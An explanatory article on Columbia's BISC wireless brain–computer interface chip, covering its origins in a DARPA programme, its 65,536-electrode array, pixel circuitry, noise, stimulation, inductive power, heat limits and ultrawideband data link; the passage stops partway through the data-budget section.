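# Columbia's BISC wireless brain implant and the AI models that read its signals

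## What BISC is and what it measures

BISC is a brain–computer interface (BCI), a system that links the brain to a computer to measure brain activity or stimulate the brain. The implant is a single silicon chip, 12 millimetres on a side and less than 50 micrometres thick, roughly the thickness of a human hair. It rests on the surface of the brain without piercing it. The chip has no battery or wires. A unit worn on the head powers it and exchanges data with it through the scalp and skull.

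A team from Columbia University, NewYork-Presbyterian hospital, Stanford University, the University of Pennsylvania and several other institutions built and tested BISC. *A wireless subdural-contained brain–computer interface* (Jung, Zeng et al., 2025) describes the device and reports recordings from a pig and from monkeys. *Nature Electronics* received the manuscript on 21 March 2025, accepted it on 22 October and published it online on 8 December. The article is in the journal's December 2025 issue, though some accounts wrongly date the work to January 2026.

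The acronym BISC has two expansions, both for the same device. Jung and colleagues give "bioelectronic interface system to the cortex", while Columbia Engineering's press release *Silicon Chips on the Brain* (2025) gives "Biological Interface System to Cortex".

### From cortex to computer

The system consists of the implant, a relay station outside the body, and software. The relay station has two pieces, a headstage worn directly over the implant and a processor module connected to it by a cable. The software runs partly on that module and partly on an ordinary computer, where a researcher chooses what to record and watches the data come in.

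When a patch of cortex under the chip becomes active, the voltage shifts slightly at a nearby electrode, a square of titanium nitride 14 micrometres wide. Circuitry directly beneath the electrode amplifies and filters the signal, and a converter elsewhere on the chip turns it into a series of numbers. The chip's controller bundles ten of these numbers into a packet, adding bits that let the receiver keep time and correct errors. An antenna on the same piece of silicon sends the packet through bone and skin as radio pulses, with a burst for a one and silence for a zero. The headstage detects the bursts and passes them along a cable to the processor module, which rebuilds the data stream and forwards it to the computer over Ethernet or Wi-Fi. Power and commands travel in the opposite direction, to the chip. Outside the body, at the computer end, models decode the recorded signals to estimate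 what an animal felt, saw or did.

The chip can also stimulate the brain with small currents, but Jung and colleagues left testing this in living animals to future work. In animals, they demonstrated only recording, from up to 1,024 of the chip's 65,536 electrodes at a time.

### Where the chip lies

Three membranes wrap the brain. The outermost, the dura mater (or dura), is thick and tough. The middle one, the arachnoid, is thin and web-like. The innermost, the pia mater (or pia), is delicate and clings to the brain's surface, even in the folds. The cortex, just beneath the pia, is the sheet of grey matter where the brain handles sensation, voluntary movement and language.

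BISC goes under the dura, in the subdural space. In a healthy head, this space is a weak interface between layers that opens into a gap only when something separates them. Anatomists would place the interface above the arachnoid, but Jung and colleagues describe the chip as resting directly on the pia. Either way, the electrodes are inside the skull, with very little tissue between them and the cortex.

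### Spikes, field potentials and frequency bands

Neurons communicate by action potentials, brief electrical pulses that travel along the cell. An electrode outside the cell records the pulse as a spike, which lasts less than two milliseconds and typically measures tens to hundreds of microvolts close to the cell. A spike is the most specific signal an electrode can pick up, because it means that one particular nearby neuron has just fired.

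Buzsáki, Anastassiou and Koch (2012), in *The origin of extracellular fields and currents*, explain that every current crossing a cell membrane adds to the voltage outside, and that the largest share usually comes from synapses, the junctions where one neuron influences another. When an excitatory synapse is active, positive ions flow into the receiving cell there, and an equal current flows out elsewhere along the cell. This creates a pair of opposite poles. The voltage from a single pole falls off as 1/*r*, where *r* is the distance to the electrode, but the voltage from a pair falls off as 1/*r*² because the two poles partly cancel. Doubling the distance therefore cuts a neuron's contribution to about a quarter, and the signal also becomes more mixed because more neurons lie at a similar distance from the electrode.

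Synaptic currents are slow enough to overlap, so the currents from thousands of cells can add up. Spikes are so short that neighbouring neurons rarely fire within the same couple of milliseconds, so their signals mostly don't add up. The local field potential (LFP) is the slow voltage that many neurons produce together near an electrode. In the textbook *Electric Brain Signals*, Halnes, Ness and colleagues reserve the term for the low-frequency part of recordings made inside brain tissue. Jung and colleagues use it more loosely, for what BISC records from the brain's surface.

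Mathematically, a fluctuating voltage is a sum of oscillations at different frequencies, measured in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). Researchers sort these frequencies into bands named after Greek letters, but the borders are conventions and vary between studies. *Motor activity in gamma and high gamma bands recorded with a Stentrode* (2025), a study of electrodes inside a blood vessel of the brain, defines alpha as 8 to 13 Hz and beta as 13 to 30 Hz. In their movement experiment, Jung and colleagues start beta at 10 Hz and divide gamma, the next band up, into low (30 to 70 Hz) and high (70 to 190 Hz) parts. For most of their work on vision, they define gamma as 30 to 90 Hz.

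The visual experiments rely mostly on gamma, and the team treats its strength as an indirect measure of how much the neurons near an electrode are spiking. Buzsáki and colleagues give a physical reason to expect some link: when many neurons fire in step, their spikes add up and contribute to the faster components of the LFP. But gamma strength reflects the combined activity of many neurons, so it can't show which one fired.

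### Damage against detail

The scalp is the least invasive place for an electrode. Electroencephalography (EEG) records from there without surgery, but the skull and scalp weaken the signal and spread it sideways. According to Buzsáki and colleagues, one scalp electrode blends activity from ten square centimetres or more, and its signal usually has little discernible relation to the firing of individual cells.

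Electrocorticography (ECoG) avoids recording through the skull by placing electrodes directly on the cortex, normally under the dura. Surgeons already use ECoG grids to locate the source of seizures in people whose epilepsy does not respond to drugs. Each conventional ECoG contact still records from a large population of neurons, spanning several cubic millimetres of tissue according to *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* (2026), a review of recordings in humans. BISC is a type of micro-ECoG, which uses much smaller and more closely spaced electrodes. Before BISC, the leading arrays had more than a thousand sites less than a millimetre apart, and several groups had found that finer spacing improved the decoding of touch, movement and speech.

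Researchers push electrodes into the cortex to record single neurons dependably. Halnes and colleagues simulated 200 milliseconds of activity in one cortical neuron and computed its effect on each kind of recording. The spike was on the order of 100 microvolts beside the cell. The neuron's effect was around half a microvolt at the cortical surface and around a tenth of a nanovolt on the scalp, a million times smaller than the spike. Only the orders of magnitude matter, since the exact values depend on the model cell and the electrode positions. Because one neuron's effect on the scalp is so small, an EEG requires a great many neurons acting together.

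Penetrating electrodes record detailed signals but damage brain tissue. *Invasive Brain–Computer Interface for Communication* (2025), a review, describes how the damage develops. Insertion can kill neurons in direct contact with the electrode, and inflammation follows. Because the electrode is often tethered while the brain moves freely, small movements keep injuring the surrounding tissue. Over time, a scar about 100 micrometres thick can form and separate the surviving neurons from the electrode, and the signal may deteriorate.

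Penetrating electrodes may keep working for longer than descriptions of surface implants tend to suggest. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (2026), a study of penetrating arrays used for speech and cursor control, found that more than 90 per cent of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes over 19 months after surgery. Signals from surface electrodes can also fade. Jung and colleagues cite ECoG recordings that stayed stable for more than a year, but *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis* (2024) describes a surface implant whose signals tracked attempted hand movement well for five years, then weakened until they barely tracked it at all by the start of the eighth year. The electrodes were probably not the main cause, because the user had a disease that destroys the neurons controlling movement, and signals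 from a separate brushing task held up better. Easier surgery and less injury are stronger reasons to record from the surface than any claim that penetrating electrodes soon stop working.

BISC sits at the surface end of this trade-off, though its electrode count can obscure this. Jung and colleagues found no large-scale spiking in the surface recordings from their animals, although the chip has enough bandwidth to capture spikes and an earlier surface array, NeuroGrid, had recorded some. BISC has been shown to measure LFPs, sampled at very closely spaced points. Because LFPs already average the activity of many cells, electrodes less than 30 micrometres apart might well have picked up nearly identical signals, so the team had to test whether the extra density added any information.

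### Cables or canisters

High density was available before BISC, and so were wireless implants. The difficulty was getting both at once.

In a conventional array, the electrodes sit on a flexible film, separate from the electronics, so every channel needs its own connection. Traditionally, long cables ran through the skin to equipment in a rack. Such cables restrict movement and raise the risk of infection and tissue damage. Neuropixels, a penetrating silicon probe that neuroscientists use in animals, avoids these separate connections by putting thousands of electrodes and their electronics on the same chip, but it still needs a wire to the outside.

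Wireless implants solved the other half of the problem. They put the amplifiers, data converters, radio and power circuits inside the body, but as separate components, many of them bought off the shelf. These fill a canister, so the surgeon must either remove a piece of skull to make room for it or place it elsewhere, such as in the chest, and run wires up to the brain. The bulk complicates the operation and any later removal or repair. The connections between the components also limit how many channels fit. *A Wireless, Minimally Invasive, Subdural-Contained Brain-Computer Interface with High Spatiotemporal Resolution* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the project, says no device had overcome both limitations together.

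BISC's designers put the electrodes, amplifiers, converter, controller, radio, antenna and power coil on one piece of silicon. They moved everything that did not have to be in the head outside it. The bulk is now in the external headstage, which Jung and colleagues acknowledge is too large in its present form for freely moving animals or people.

### From a military contract to a journal article

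The project began with Neural Engineering System Design (NESD), a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched in January 2016. Interfaces then approved for human use had about 100 channels, each pooling signals from tens of thousands of neurons. DARPA's *Bridging the Bio-Electronic Divide* (2016) set the goal of an implant no bigger than one cubic centimetre that could communicate individually with up to a million neurons. The agency expected to spend up to $65 million over four years. It also wanted the system to stimulate at least 100,000 neurons as well as read signals, according to Discover's *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Meld Mind and Machine*.

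In July 2017, DARPA's *Towards a High-Resolution, Implantable Neural Interface* announced contracts for six teams. A group at Brown University proposed up to 100,000 free-standing sensors, each smaller than a millimetre, scattered on or in the cortex. The company Paradromics wanted large bundles of penetrating microwires, and a team at Berkeley planned to detect and control neurons with light. Columbia's team, under the electrical engineer Ken Shepard, proposed to lay one flexible chip over the visual cortex and power it from a relay station worn on the head, a design recognisable in BISC eight years later.

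Columbia Engineering's *Researchers Revolutionize Brain-Computer Interfaces Using Silicon Electronics* put the award at $15.8 million over four years and described a planned chip with more than one million electrodes. The team also planned to apply for permission to begin human experiments at the end of that period, which Shepard called "a very aggressive timeline". The work in the 2025 article fell short of these plans. The chip has about a fifteenth of the planned electrodes and records populations of neurons, although DARPA had asked for recordings of individual ones, and the article covers only animals. The team easily beat the size target, since the implant's 7.2 cubic millimetres are less than one per cent of the volume that DARPA allowed.

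The first full account of the circuit came in 2023, at a symposium on chip design. In *A Wireless, Mechanically Flexible, 25µm-Thick, 65,536-Channel Subdural Surface Recording and Stimulating Microelectrode Array*, Zeng, Jung and colleagues reported bench measurements of the chip and its radio link and showed LFPs recorded wirelessly from a pig, but did not yet try to decode anything. In May 2024 the team posted a preprint, a paper made public before peer review. *Stable, chronic in-vivo recordings* (Jung, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) added long-term animal work, lasting up to two weeks in pigs and up to two months in monkeys, with decoding from the areas of cortex that handle touch, movement and vision. Columbia's press release of December 2025 still lists the study under the preprint's title, so readers may mistake it for two studies.

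By the time of the journal article, the list of authors had grown to 41. Taesung Jung and Nanyu Zeng, both engineers in Shepard's group, are joint first authors; Zeng has since founded a company to commercialise the chip. Shepard guided the engineering and is a corresponding author, along with Andreas Tolias, a neuroscientist at Stanford who trains AI models on large sets of neural recordings. Tolias's laboratory took part in the vision experiments. Bijan Pesaran of the University of Pennsylvania worked on the movement experiments, and Brett Youngerman, a neurosurgeon at Columbia and NewYork-Presbyterian, was the chief clinical collaborator. DARPA funded part of the work through the 2017 contract. The National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and a medical research programme of the US Department of Defense also paid for part of it.

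## Recording from 65,536 electrodes on one chip

BISC's 65,536 electrodes, each 14 micrometres wide, form a 256 by 256 grid. The centres of neighbouring electrodes are 26.5 micrometres apart in one direction and 29 in the other. That makes the grid 6.8 by 7.4 millimetres, about a third of the chip's area.

The chip can record from at most 1,024 of its 65,536 electrodes at a time, or one in 64, so users first have to choose which ones to use.

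### Why only 1,024 at a time

The tightest limit is the radio link out of the head, which carries 108.48 million bits a second. Each sample takes up an average of 12.5 bits, ten for the measurement and the rest for timing and error correction. The chip can therefore send 8.68 million samples a second, the figure given in *A Minimally Invasive High-Bandwidth Wireless Brain-Computer Interface Platform* (2024), a doctoral thesis from the project. It has two modes that use all of this capacity, one recording 256 channels at 33,900 samples a second each and the other recording 1,024 channels at 8,475 samples a second each.

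Recording every electrode at the slower rate would need a link 64 times faster, carrying nearly seven billion bits a second. Dividing the existing sampling capacity among all the electrodes would leave each with 132 samples a second. Samples can represent only frequencies up to half the sampling rate, here 66 hertz, so the upper part of the gamma band would be lost.

Power is another obstacle. Four neighbouring electrodes share an amplifier, so the array has 16,384 amplifiers, and the chip switches on only the 256 it is using. Each amplifier draws roughly 7.5 microwatts, estimated from the supply voltage and a typical bias current. At that rate, the 256 active amplifiers would draw about two milliwatts, but all 16,384 would draw more than 120 milliwatts, about twice what the entire implant consumes.

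The chip is limited to 1,024 channels partly because its designers chose sampling rates high enough to capture spikes. The surface recordings have not shown spikes on any large scale, and the animal experiments did not use this capability. Recording local field potentials takes far fewer samples. For their work on touch and movement, Jung and colleagues reduced the data after recording to about 2,100 samples a second per channel. If the chip itself sampled at that rate, the same radio link could carry about 4,100 channels. The *Nature Electronics* article proposes a future version with a narrower frequency range and more channels.

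### Choosing a block of pixels

Each two-by-two group of electrodes and the circuitry beneath it form a pixel measuring 53 by 58 micrometres. The array has 128 rows and 128 columns of pixels. Every recording uses 256 pixels, in 16 evenly spaced rows and 16 evenly spaced columns. The chip can skip zero to seven rows between selected rows and zero to seven columns between selected columns, and the two settings can differ.

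In the 256-channel mode, the amplifier in each selected pixel stays connected to one of its four electrodes. In the 1,024-channel mode, it switches among all four in turn, so each electrode gets a quarter of the samples.

Suppose a researcher wants the finest detail in the top-left corner of the array. The pixels are numbered from left to right and top to bottom, starting at 1. Without skipping any pixels, the chip selects pixels 1 to 16 in the top row, 129 to 144 in the second row, and so on down to 1,921 to 1,936 in the sixteenth. Recording all four electrodes in each pixel gives a patch of 32 by 32 electrodes at the array's full density. The patch measures 0.85 by 0.93 millimetres and covers a sixty-fourth of the array.

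The chip doesn't record anything outside the patch until the researcher moves the block. Mapping a quarter of the array at full density in a monkey took 16 sessions over eight days. Researchers can join recordings from different days into a map of something stable, such as which part of the visual field each site responds to, but those recordings can't show how a single burst of activity spread across the whole quarter.

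To cover the whole array at once, the researcher can skip seven columns and seven rows between selected pixels. This selects pixels 1, 9, 17 and so on up to 121 in the top row, and the next selected row starts at pixel 1,025. With one electrode per pixel, this gives 256 channels spaced 424 by 464 micrometres apart and spanning 6.4 by 7.0 millimetres. The wide spacing loses fine detail. A repeating pattern on the cortex needs at least two electrodes per cycle, so this arrangement can't resolve a wave shorter than about 0.9 millimetres, and a shorter wave may falsely appear in the data as a longer one.

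No setting spreads 1,024 channels evenly over the array. Using all four electrodes in each of 256 widely spaced pixels produces tight clusters of four. Among the intermediate settings, skipping three rows and three columns covers about 3.2 by 3.5 millimetres, while skipping seven columns but no rows covers a long strip less than a millimetre high.

Zeng and colleagues reported that the chip can move the block every 100 microseconds. Switching quickly between blocks would still divide the same 8.68 million samples a second among more electrodes, so it wouldn't get around the limit.

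### Inside a pixel

The pixel's layout comes from camera sensors that have an amplifier at every light detector. A long wire between an electrode and its amplifier would pick up interference from the 13.56-megahertz field that powers the implant. In BISC, this connection is no more than 20 micrometres long. The drawback is that the amplifier, its control logic and the stimulation switches must all fit in 53 by 58 micrometres.

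The shortage of space matters most for handling steady voltages. A metal electrode in body fluid develops a constant voltage, called an electrochemical offset, which varies between electrodes and can be much larger than the brain's signals. BISC multiplies its input by at least 484. If an offset of 25 millivolts got through, the output would have to reach about 12 volts, but the pixel's supply spans only three volts, from −1.5 to +1.5.

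Engineers have several standard ways to handle this offset. They can put a capacitor between the electrode and the amplifier to block the steady (DC) offset and pass the changing signal. They can add a feedback circuit that measures the offset and subtracts it, or use a converter with a range wide enough to cover both the offset and the signal. Jung and colleagues rejected all of these because the circuits would not fit in the pixel.

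The team solved this by making the electrode double as the capacitor, so the capacitor takes up no circuit area in the pixel. When titanium nitride touches fluid, charge gathers on both sides of the boundary but mostly doesn't cross it, as on the two plates of a capacitor. The team measured an impedance, or opposition to alternating current, of 205 kilohms at 1,000 hertz. A capacitor's capacitance is *C* = 1/(2π*fZ*), where *f* is the frequency and *Z* the impedance, which gives about 0.77 nanofarads.

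The capacitance and a set of transistors that act as a very large, adjustable resistor form a high-pass filter, which weakens slow signals and blocks steady ones. The filter's cutoff can be set to about 4, 13 or 54 hertz, and brain signals below the cutoff also lose strength. The team used the 13-hertz setting for its recordings of touch and movement. At that setting, a simple filter of this kind reduces a 3-hertz oscillation to about a fifth of its original size.

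The signal then goes through these steps:

1. **Integration.** The amplifier compares the electrode's voltage with that of a reference electrode elsewhere on the chip. It turns the difference into a current and collects the charge on a capacitor for about 29 microseconds. The gain is *gT*/*C*, where *g* is the current produced per volt of input, *T* the collection time and *C* the size of the collecting capacitor. At a bias current of 2.5 microamperes, *g* is 60 microamperes per volt and *C* is 5.44 picofarads, so the gain is about 324. A signal of 100 microvolts becomes 32 millivolts.

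2. **Chopping.** Small transistors have offsets of their own and are noisy at low frequencies. Halfway through each collection period, switches reverse the connections on both sides of the amplifier. The brain signal passes through both reversals and keeps its sign. The amplifier's own offset passes through only one, so it adds to the total in the first half of the period and subtracts from it in the second. The two contributions cancel, along with most of the slow noise.

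3. **Readout and reset.** Switches pass the collected charge out of the pixel, then empty the capacitor for the next sample.

4. **Shared amplification.** A single adjustable amplifier serves all the active pixels in turn and brings the total gain to between 484 and 1,620. It takes in charge instead of voltage because the compact capacitors in the pixels distort voltages. Reading the voltage directly would have limited the accuracy of the whole system to about seven bits.

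5. **Conversion.** Two ten-bit converters take turns turning the result into a whole number from 0 to 1,023. Each works by repeated halving: it tests whether the voltage lies in the upper or lower half of the range, then does the same within that half, ten times over.

Integration also acts as a filter that reduces aliasing, an error in which an oscillation too fast for the sampling rate looks like a slower one. The ups and downs of a very fast oscillation largely cancel during a 29-microsecond collection period. The effective cutoff is about 15 kilohertz, just under half the sampling rate in the 256-channel mode. A conventional filter would have needed bulkier components.

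### Saturated and dead channels

The electrode is an imperfect substitute for a blocking capacitor. According to Jung and colleagues, the pixel can reject offsets of up to 25 millivolts. A larger offset can push the amplified signal to the end of the converter's range. The channel is then saturated, with its output stuck near 0 or 1,023 and no usable brain signal in its data. Because all the active pixels share one gain setting, a researcher can't lower the gain on one channel without lowering it on all of them.

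The *Nature Electronics* article reports bench tests with the electrodes in salt solution. The gain measurements include 255 of 256 channels at the lowest gain but only 235 at the highest. When the team varied the high-pass filter instead, the measurements included all 256 channels at the 54-hertz setting but 244 at 4 hertz, where slow drifts pass more easily. Saturation would produce both patterns, though other faults may have contributed.

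According to the same article, more than 90 per cent of channels work on a typical device. The noise figures include 15,163 of 16,384 channels (93 per cent) when the team recorded one electrode per pixel, and 62,245 of 65,536 (95 per cent) when it recorded all four. The bench setup may explain some of the missing channels, because sealant covered up to 5 per cent of the electrodes, at the edge of the array.

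The share of usable channels was lower in animals than on the bench. In the pig, the team discarded 25 of 256 channels at the start as dead or saturated, and only 158 (62 per cent) stayed free of saturation throughout the experiment. In the monkey used to study movement, 180 of 256 (70 per cent) stayed usable across all sessions. The bench and animal figures measure different things, since a channel could count as working on the bench but go out of range during an experiment. The animal figures are more useful for planning an experiment, though they come from one pig and one monkey.

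In its maps of brain activity from the movement recordings, the team filled in an average of 15 saturated channels per session with the mean of their working neighbours and left about 46 blank. The model that decoded movement used only the 180 reliable channels, without these estimates.

### Noise in the two modes

The chip's output fluctuates even when there is no brain signal. Engineers express this noise as the voltage at the electrode that would produce the same fluctuation, so that it is easy to compare with a real signal. Jung and colleagues measured it with the electrodes in salt solution, inside a metal enclosure that blocked interference. Between 10 hertz and 4 kilohertz, the noise averaged 7.68 microvolts in the 256-channel mode and 16.51 microvolts in the 1,024-channel mode, with standard deviations across channels of 3.11 and 6.85 microvolts.

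Aliasing probably accounts for most of the difference between the modes. In the 1,024-channel mode, the amplifier still spends about 29 microseconds on each electrode but returns to it only every 118 microseconds. The filter still passes frequencies up to about 15 kilohertz, while the samples can represent only those below 4.2 kilohertz, so noise between those two frequencies folds down into the recorded range. Fitting the same total noise into a quarter of the frequency range quadruples its power at each frequency and therefore doubles its voltage, which is close to the measured ratio of 2.15.

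The dense mode therefore reduces signal quality as well as coverage, but averaging can recover some of the signal quality. If the noise on a pixel's four electrodes is independent, averaging their signals halves the noise to about 8.3 microvolts. This is close to the noise level in the 256-channel mode, but averaging loses the extra spatial detail.

Most of this noise lies at frequencies above those of the local field potential. Below 1 kilohertz, the noise is less than 5 microvolts in the 256-channel mode and less than 8 in the 1,024-channel mode, according to the article. Averaging 100 repeated trials, as in the pig experiment, reduces random noise to a tenth of its single-trial level.

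Single neurons are much harder to detect. Halnes and colleagues simulated the signal from one neuron at the cortical surface and got around half a microvolt, about a fifteenth of the noise in BISC's quieter mode. This rough comparison suggests one reason the BISC team saw no large-scale spiking.

Zeng and colleagues had reported much lower noise in 2023, with 4.3 microvolts in the 256-channel mode and 8.7 in the 1,024-channel mode over the same frequency range. Those figures came from a single test pixel with its inputs shorted (connected directly together), so they include only the circuit's noise, without an electrode or fluid, and don't show how much pixels vary. The later figures come from thousands of channels with real electrodes and are the better guide to what a user would get. Noise from independent sources adds as squares, so the increase from 4.3 to 7.68 microvolts implies about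 6.4 microvolts from everything the shorted pixel left out. On this estimate, the amplifier is no longer the largest source of noise once the electrodes are in fluid.

### Stimulation circuits

Each of the 16,384 pixels also has switches for sending current into the cortex, but the current comes from a shared generator, which the designers put outside the array to save space. Researchers can choose which pixels to use, but at any moment all the selected pixels deliver pulses with the same timing and share the generator's output. Stanford Bio-X, a research institute at Stanford University, lists "16,384 stimulation channels" among the chip's features, but these channels cannot deliver 16,384 independent currents at once.

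A pulse has three phases. The generator drives current in one direction and then an equal current in the other, so the second phase removes the charge left by the first. The chip then grounds the electrodes to drain any remaining charge. Each phase can last up to 350 microseconds, and the current can range from 10 microamperes to 1.02 milliamperes. The generator can hold the current steady only while the voltage stays within ±1.4 volts.

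This voltage limit, together with the size of the electrodes, restricts what a single pixel can do. The following calculation gives only a rough upper bound. A pixel stimulates through all four of its electrodes, so its capacitance is about 4 × 0.77, or 3.1 nanofarads. The charge on a capacitor is its capacitance times its voltage:

*Q* = *CV* = 3.1 nanofarads × 1.4 volts ≈ 4.3 nanocoulombs

The weakest current, 10 microamperes, delivers 3.5 nanocoulombs over a full 350-microsecond phase, just less than the charge that would bring one pixel to its voltage limit. At 100 microamperes, Zeng and colleagues' maximum per pixel, one pixel would reach that limit after about 43 microseconds. The strongest current for the longest phase delivers 357 nanocoulombs and would need at least 83 pixels, a patch about half a millimetre across.

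The real limit is probably lower. The resistance of the fluid and tissue uses some of the available voltage, and unwanted chemical reactions might begin at the electrode before it reaches 1.4 volts. The capacitance was measured with a small alternating voltage and may differ during a strong pulse.

The designers therefore let pixels work in groups, from a single pixel up to the entire array, with each group acting as one electrode. Larger groups can deliver more charge but spread it over more cortex, so strong stimulation can't be targeted as finely as the spacing between electrodes. Current can also flow out of one group and into another, provided both occupy the same columns, though their heights can differ. The chip can select a new set of pixels within 100 microseconds.

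The chip can't record and stimulate at the same time. It powers only one set of circuits at a time, and switching between them takes about a millisecond, so it would miss the first millisecond of the brain's response to a pulse.

Both research teams checked the pulses in salt solution, and surgeons confirmed during the pig's operation that the stimulation circuit worked. But the *Nature Electronics* article reports no stimulation experiments in animals. It is still unknown whether pulses from the chip can produce a sensation or movement, or whether repeated use would harm the tissue or the electrodes.

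## Powering the implant and getting the data out

BISC works only while the headstage sits over it, because power, commands and data must pass through roughly 1.5 centimetres of scalp, bone and other tissue. A magnetic field that oscillates 13.56 million times a second (13.56 MHz) carries the power, and radio bursts at about 300 times that frequency (4 GHz) carry the data. Heat limits both links, because the brain tolerates very little warming.

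### Power through the skull

The headstage contains a flat square spiral of thick copper, 3.6 centimetres across. Alternating current in this coil produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in a smaller coil in the chip's top metal layers. Wireless phone chargers use the same principle, called inductive coupling. On the chip, a rectifier turns the alternating current into a steady voltage, and further circuits convert that to the +1.5 and −1.5 volts the electronics need.

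Most of the power never reaches the chip. Jung and colleagues tested the link with chicken breast in place of human tissue. At a distance of 1.5 centimetres, the *Nature Electronics* article gives an efficiency of −10.5 decibels. Decibels are logarithmic, so the fraction that gets through is:

10^(−10.5/10) ≈ 0.089

The implant consumes 64 milliwatts, so at 8.9% efficiency the headstage must transmit roughly 64 ÷ 0.089, or 720 milliwatts. The power needed could be higher, because the efficiency figure assumes a perfectly matched power source and the headstage's amplifier wastes some power. It could also be lower, because the 64 milliwatts already include losses in the implant's coil, which the efficiency figure may count a second time.

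The power reaching the chip changes whenever the headstage shifts, so the relay station keeps adjusting it. The station regularly reads the voltage at the chip's rectifier, in steps of 0.1 volts from 2.0 to 2.7. A reading much above 2 volts means the chip is receiving more power than it can use, and the excess turns into heat. The headstage then lowers its amplifier's supply voltage.

Another feedback loop keeps the coil in tune. A coil and a capacitor together have a resonant frequency, at which a small driving voltage produces a large current:

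*f* = 1/(2π√(*LC*))

Here *L* is the coil's inductance and *C* the capacitance. The headstage's coil has an inductance of 885 nanohenries, so in this simple model it resonates at 13.56 megahertz with about 156 picofarads. A change in alignment, surroundings or the chip's workload can pull the link off resonance. The headstage monitors the current its amplifier draws and switches capacitors in or out in steps of 1 picofarad. Each step moves the resonance by about 0.3 per cent.

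### A clock from the power signal

Digital circuits need a clock, a regular signal that times their operations. BISC derives its clock from the oscillations of the power signal, because the quartz crystal used in most devices would be far too bulky for this implant. A circuit called a phase-locked loop multiplies the signal's 13.56-megahertz frequency by 16, and dividers then produce the slower clocks for the rest of the chip.

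BISC takes its clock from the 13.56-megahertz power signal, so its data rates are multiples of that frequency. The chip sends 8 × 13.56 = 108.48 million bits a second and receives 4 × 13.56 = 54.24 million. In the 1,024-channel mode, it samples each channel once every 1,600 cycles of the power signal, or 8,475 times a second. The headstage runs from the same 13.56-megahertz reference, so the two clocks can't drift apart. If the power link fails, the clock stops too, but the chip has no battery and would stop anyway.

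### Heat and absorption

Almost all the power the implant uses turns into heat at the surface of the brain. Of the 64 milliwatts it consumes, the radio uses about 12, the digital controller up to 10, and the active amplifiers about 2. That leaves roughly 40 for the converters, the shared amplifier and losses in the coil and power circuits.

A larger chip spreads the same heat over more tissue, so safety guidelines divide power by area. For BISC, that gives:

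64 milliwatts ÷ 144 square millimetres ≈ 0.44 milliwatts per square millimetre

The *Nature Electronics* article uses a guideline of 0.5, which would allow 72 milliwatts. BISC meets it with about 8 milliwatts to spare.

Several of BISC's designers have also used a stricter limit. *MINDFUL* (Eichler, Gilhotra and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of how implants could grow, sets the maximum at 0.4 milliwatts per square millimetre to keep the brain from warming by more than 1 to 2 °C. For BISC's area, that allows 57.6 milliwatts, so a chip drawing 64 milliwatts would exceed the limit by 11 per cent.

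Eichler and colleagues nevertheless count BISC as safe because they list it at 0.27 milliwatts per square millimetre. That is about 39 milliwatts in total, in line with the 38.8 that Zeng and colleagues reported in 2023. The later figure of 64 milliwatts includes losses in the implant's coil, while Zeng and colleagues don't break theirs down. Coil losses also heat the chip, so 64 milliwatts is the safer number to plan with.

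These calculations also assume that heat leaves the chip evenly. Eichler and colleagues justify this by noting that silicon conducts heat much better than brain tissue. The argument may be weaker for BISC because its silicon is only about 25 micrometres thick, which leaves little material to carry heat sideways.

Zeng and colleagues reported that the chip ran at 37 °C in still air, as measured with a thermal camera. Air carries heat away poorly, but the brain is already at about 37 °C, and blood flow cools it in ways that a bench test can't reproduce. The air tests therefore can't show how much a working chip warms living cortex, which is the important measurement.

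The power link can also heat tissue directly, since a changing magnetic field drives small currents through anything that conducts. Engineers measure this as the specific absorption rate (SAR), the power absorbed per kilogram of tissue:

SAR = *σE*²/*ρ*

Here *σ* is the tissue's electrical conductivity, *E* the strength of the electric field inside it and *ρ* its density. Doubling the field quadruples the absorption, so a more efficient link is also safer. The team worked to a limit of 2 watts per kilogram. Jung and colleagues' preprint attributes this limit to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), while the journal article cites a standard from the IEEE, an engineering body. In a simulation with a six-layer head model and the chip 1.5 centimetres deep, the system stayed below the limit. A deeper implant would need a stronger field, leaving less margin.

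### Bursts and silence

The data link has to be fast but only needs to reach a few centimetres. According to Eichler and colleagues, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth either use too much power for an implant or can't carry enough data. BISC uses ultrawideband (UWB) radio, which sends very short pulses spread over a wide range of frequencies, in this case 3.6 to 4.3 gigahertz.

The chip sends a one by switching on an oscillator for 1.3 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), long enough for about five cycles of a 4-gigahertz wave, and sends a zero by leaving the oscillator off. Each bit has a slot of 9.2 nanoseconds, so the oscillator is off about 86 per cent of the time even during a run of ones. Each pulse takes 39 picojoules. If half the bits are ones, the pulses use about 2 milliwatts, a small part of what the radio consumes. Zeng and colleagues reported energy use of 50 picojoules for each bit sent and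 200 for each bit received.

In a simulation with 2 centimetres of tissue, the bursts lost 50 decibels, so only a hundred-thousandth of their power got through. The headstage amplifies what arrives, filters out other frequencies and checks whether the signal's strength has crossed a threshold. It responds to a burst's energy rather than its exact frequency, so the chip doesn't need a precise 4-gigahertz reference. Echoes could be mistaken for extra bursts, so the detector waits 6 nanoseconds after each burst for them to die away.

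The chip sends and receives data through a single antenna. A switch alternates between the two directions, fitting two outgoing bits and one incoming bit into every 18.4 nanoseconds. A researcher can therefore send a stop command while a recording is still streaming out.

Radio regulations limit how strongly the headstage can transmit. Jung and colleagues worked out the minimum power for commands to reach the chip with fewer than one error in ten billion bits. They used dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt, which turn multiplication into addition:

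| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Background noise at body temperature, per hertz | −173.6 dBm |
| Allowance for 54.24 million bits a second | +77.3 dB |
| Signal strength needed above the noise | +17 dB |
| Noise added by the chip's receiver | +5 dB |
| Loss in tissue | +50 dB |
| **Minimum transmitted power** | **−24.3 dBm** |

That is about 4 microwatts. The FCC's rules allow −14.3 dBm, or about 37 microwatts, over the 500-megahertz bandwidth the team assumed. The tenfold margin leaves room for a poorly placed headstage or variation between chips.

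### The data budget

The chip sends its recordings in packets of 125 bits. Each packet holds ten samples of ten bits, or 100 bits of data. Of the other 25 bits, eight form an error-correcting code that can repair one wrong bit and detect two. The rest mainly help the receiver find the start of each packet and put the samples in order. In the 1,024-channel mode, the total is:

1,024 channels × 8,475 samples a second × 10 bits = 86.78 million bits a second

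86.78 million × 125/100 = 108.48 million bits a second

This is exactly the link's capacity. The same arithmetic shows what other arrangements would need:

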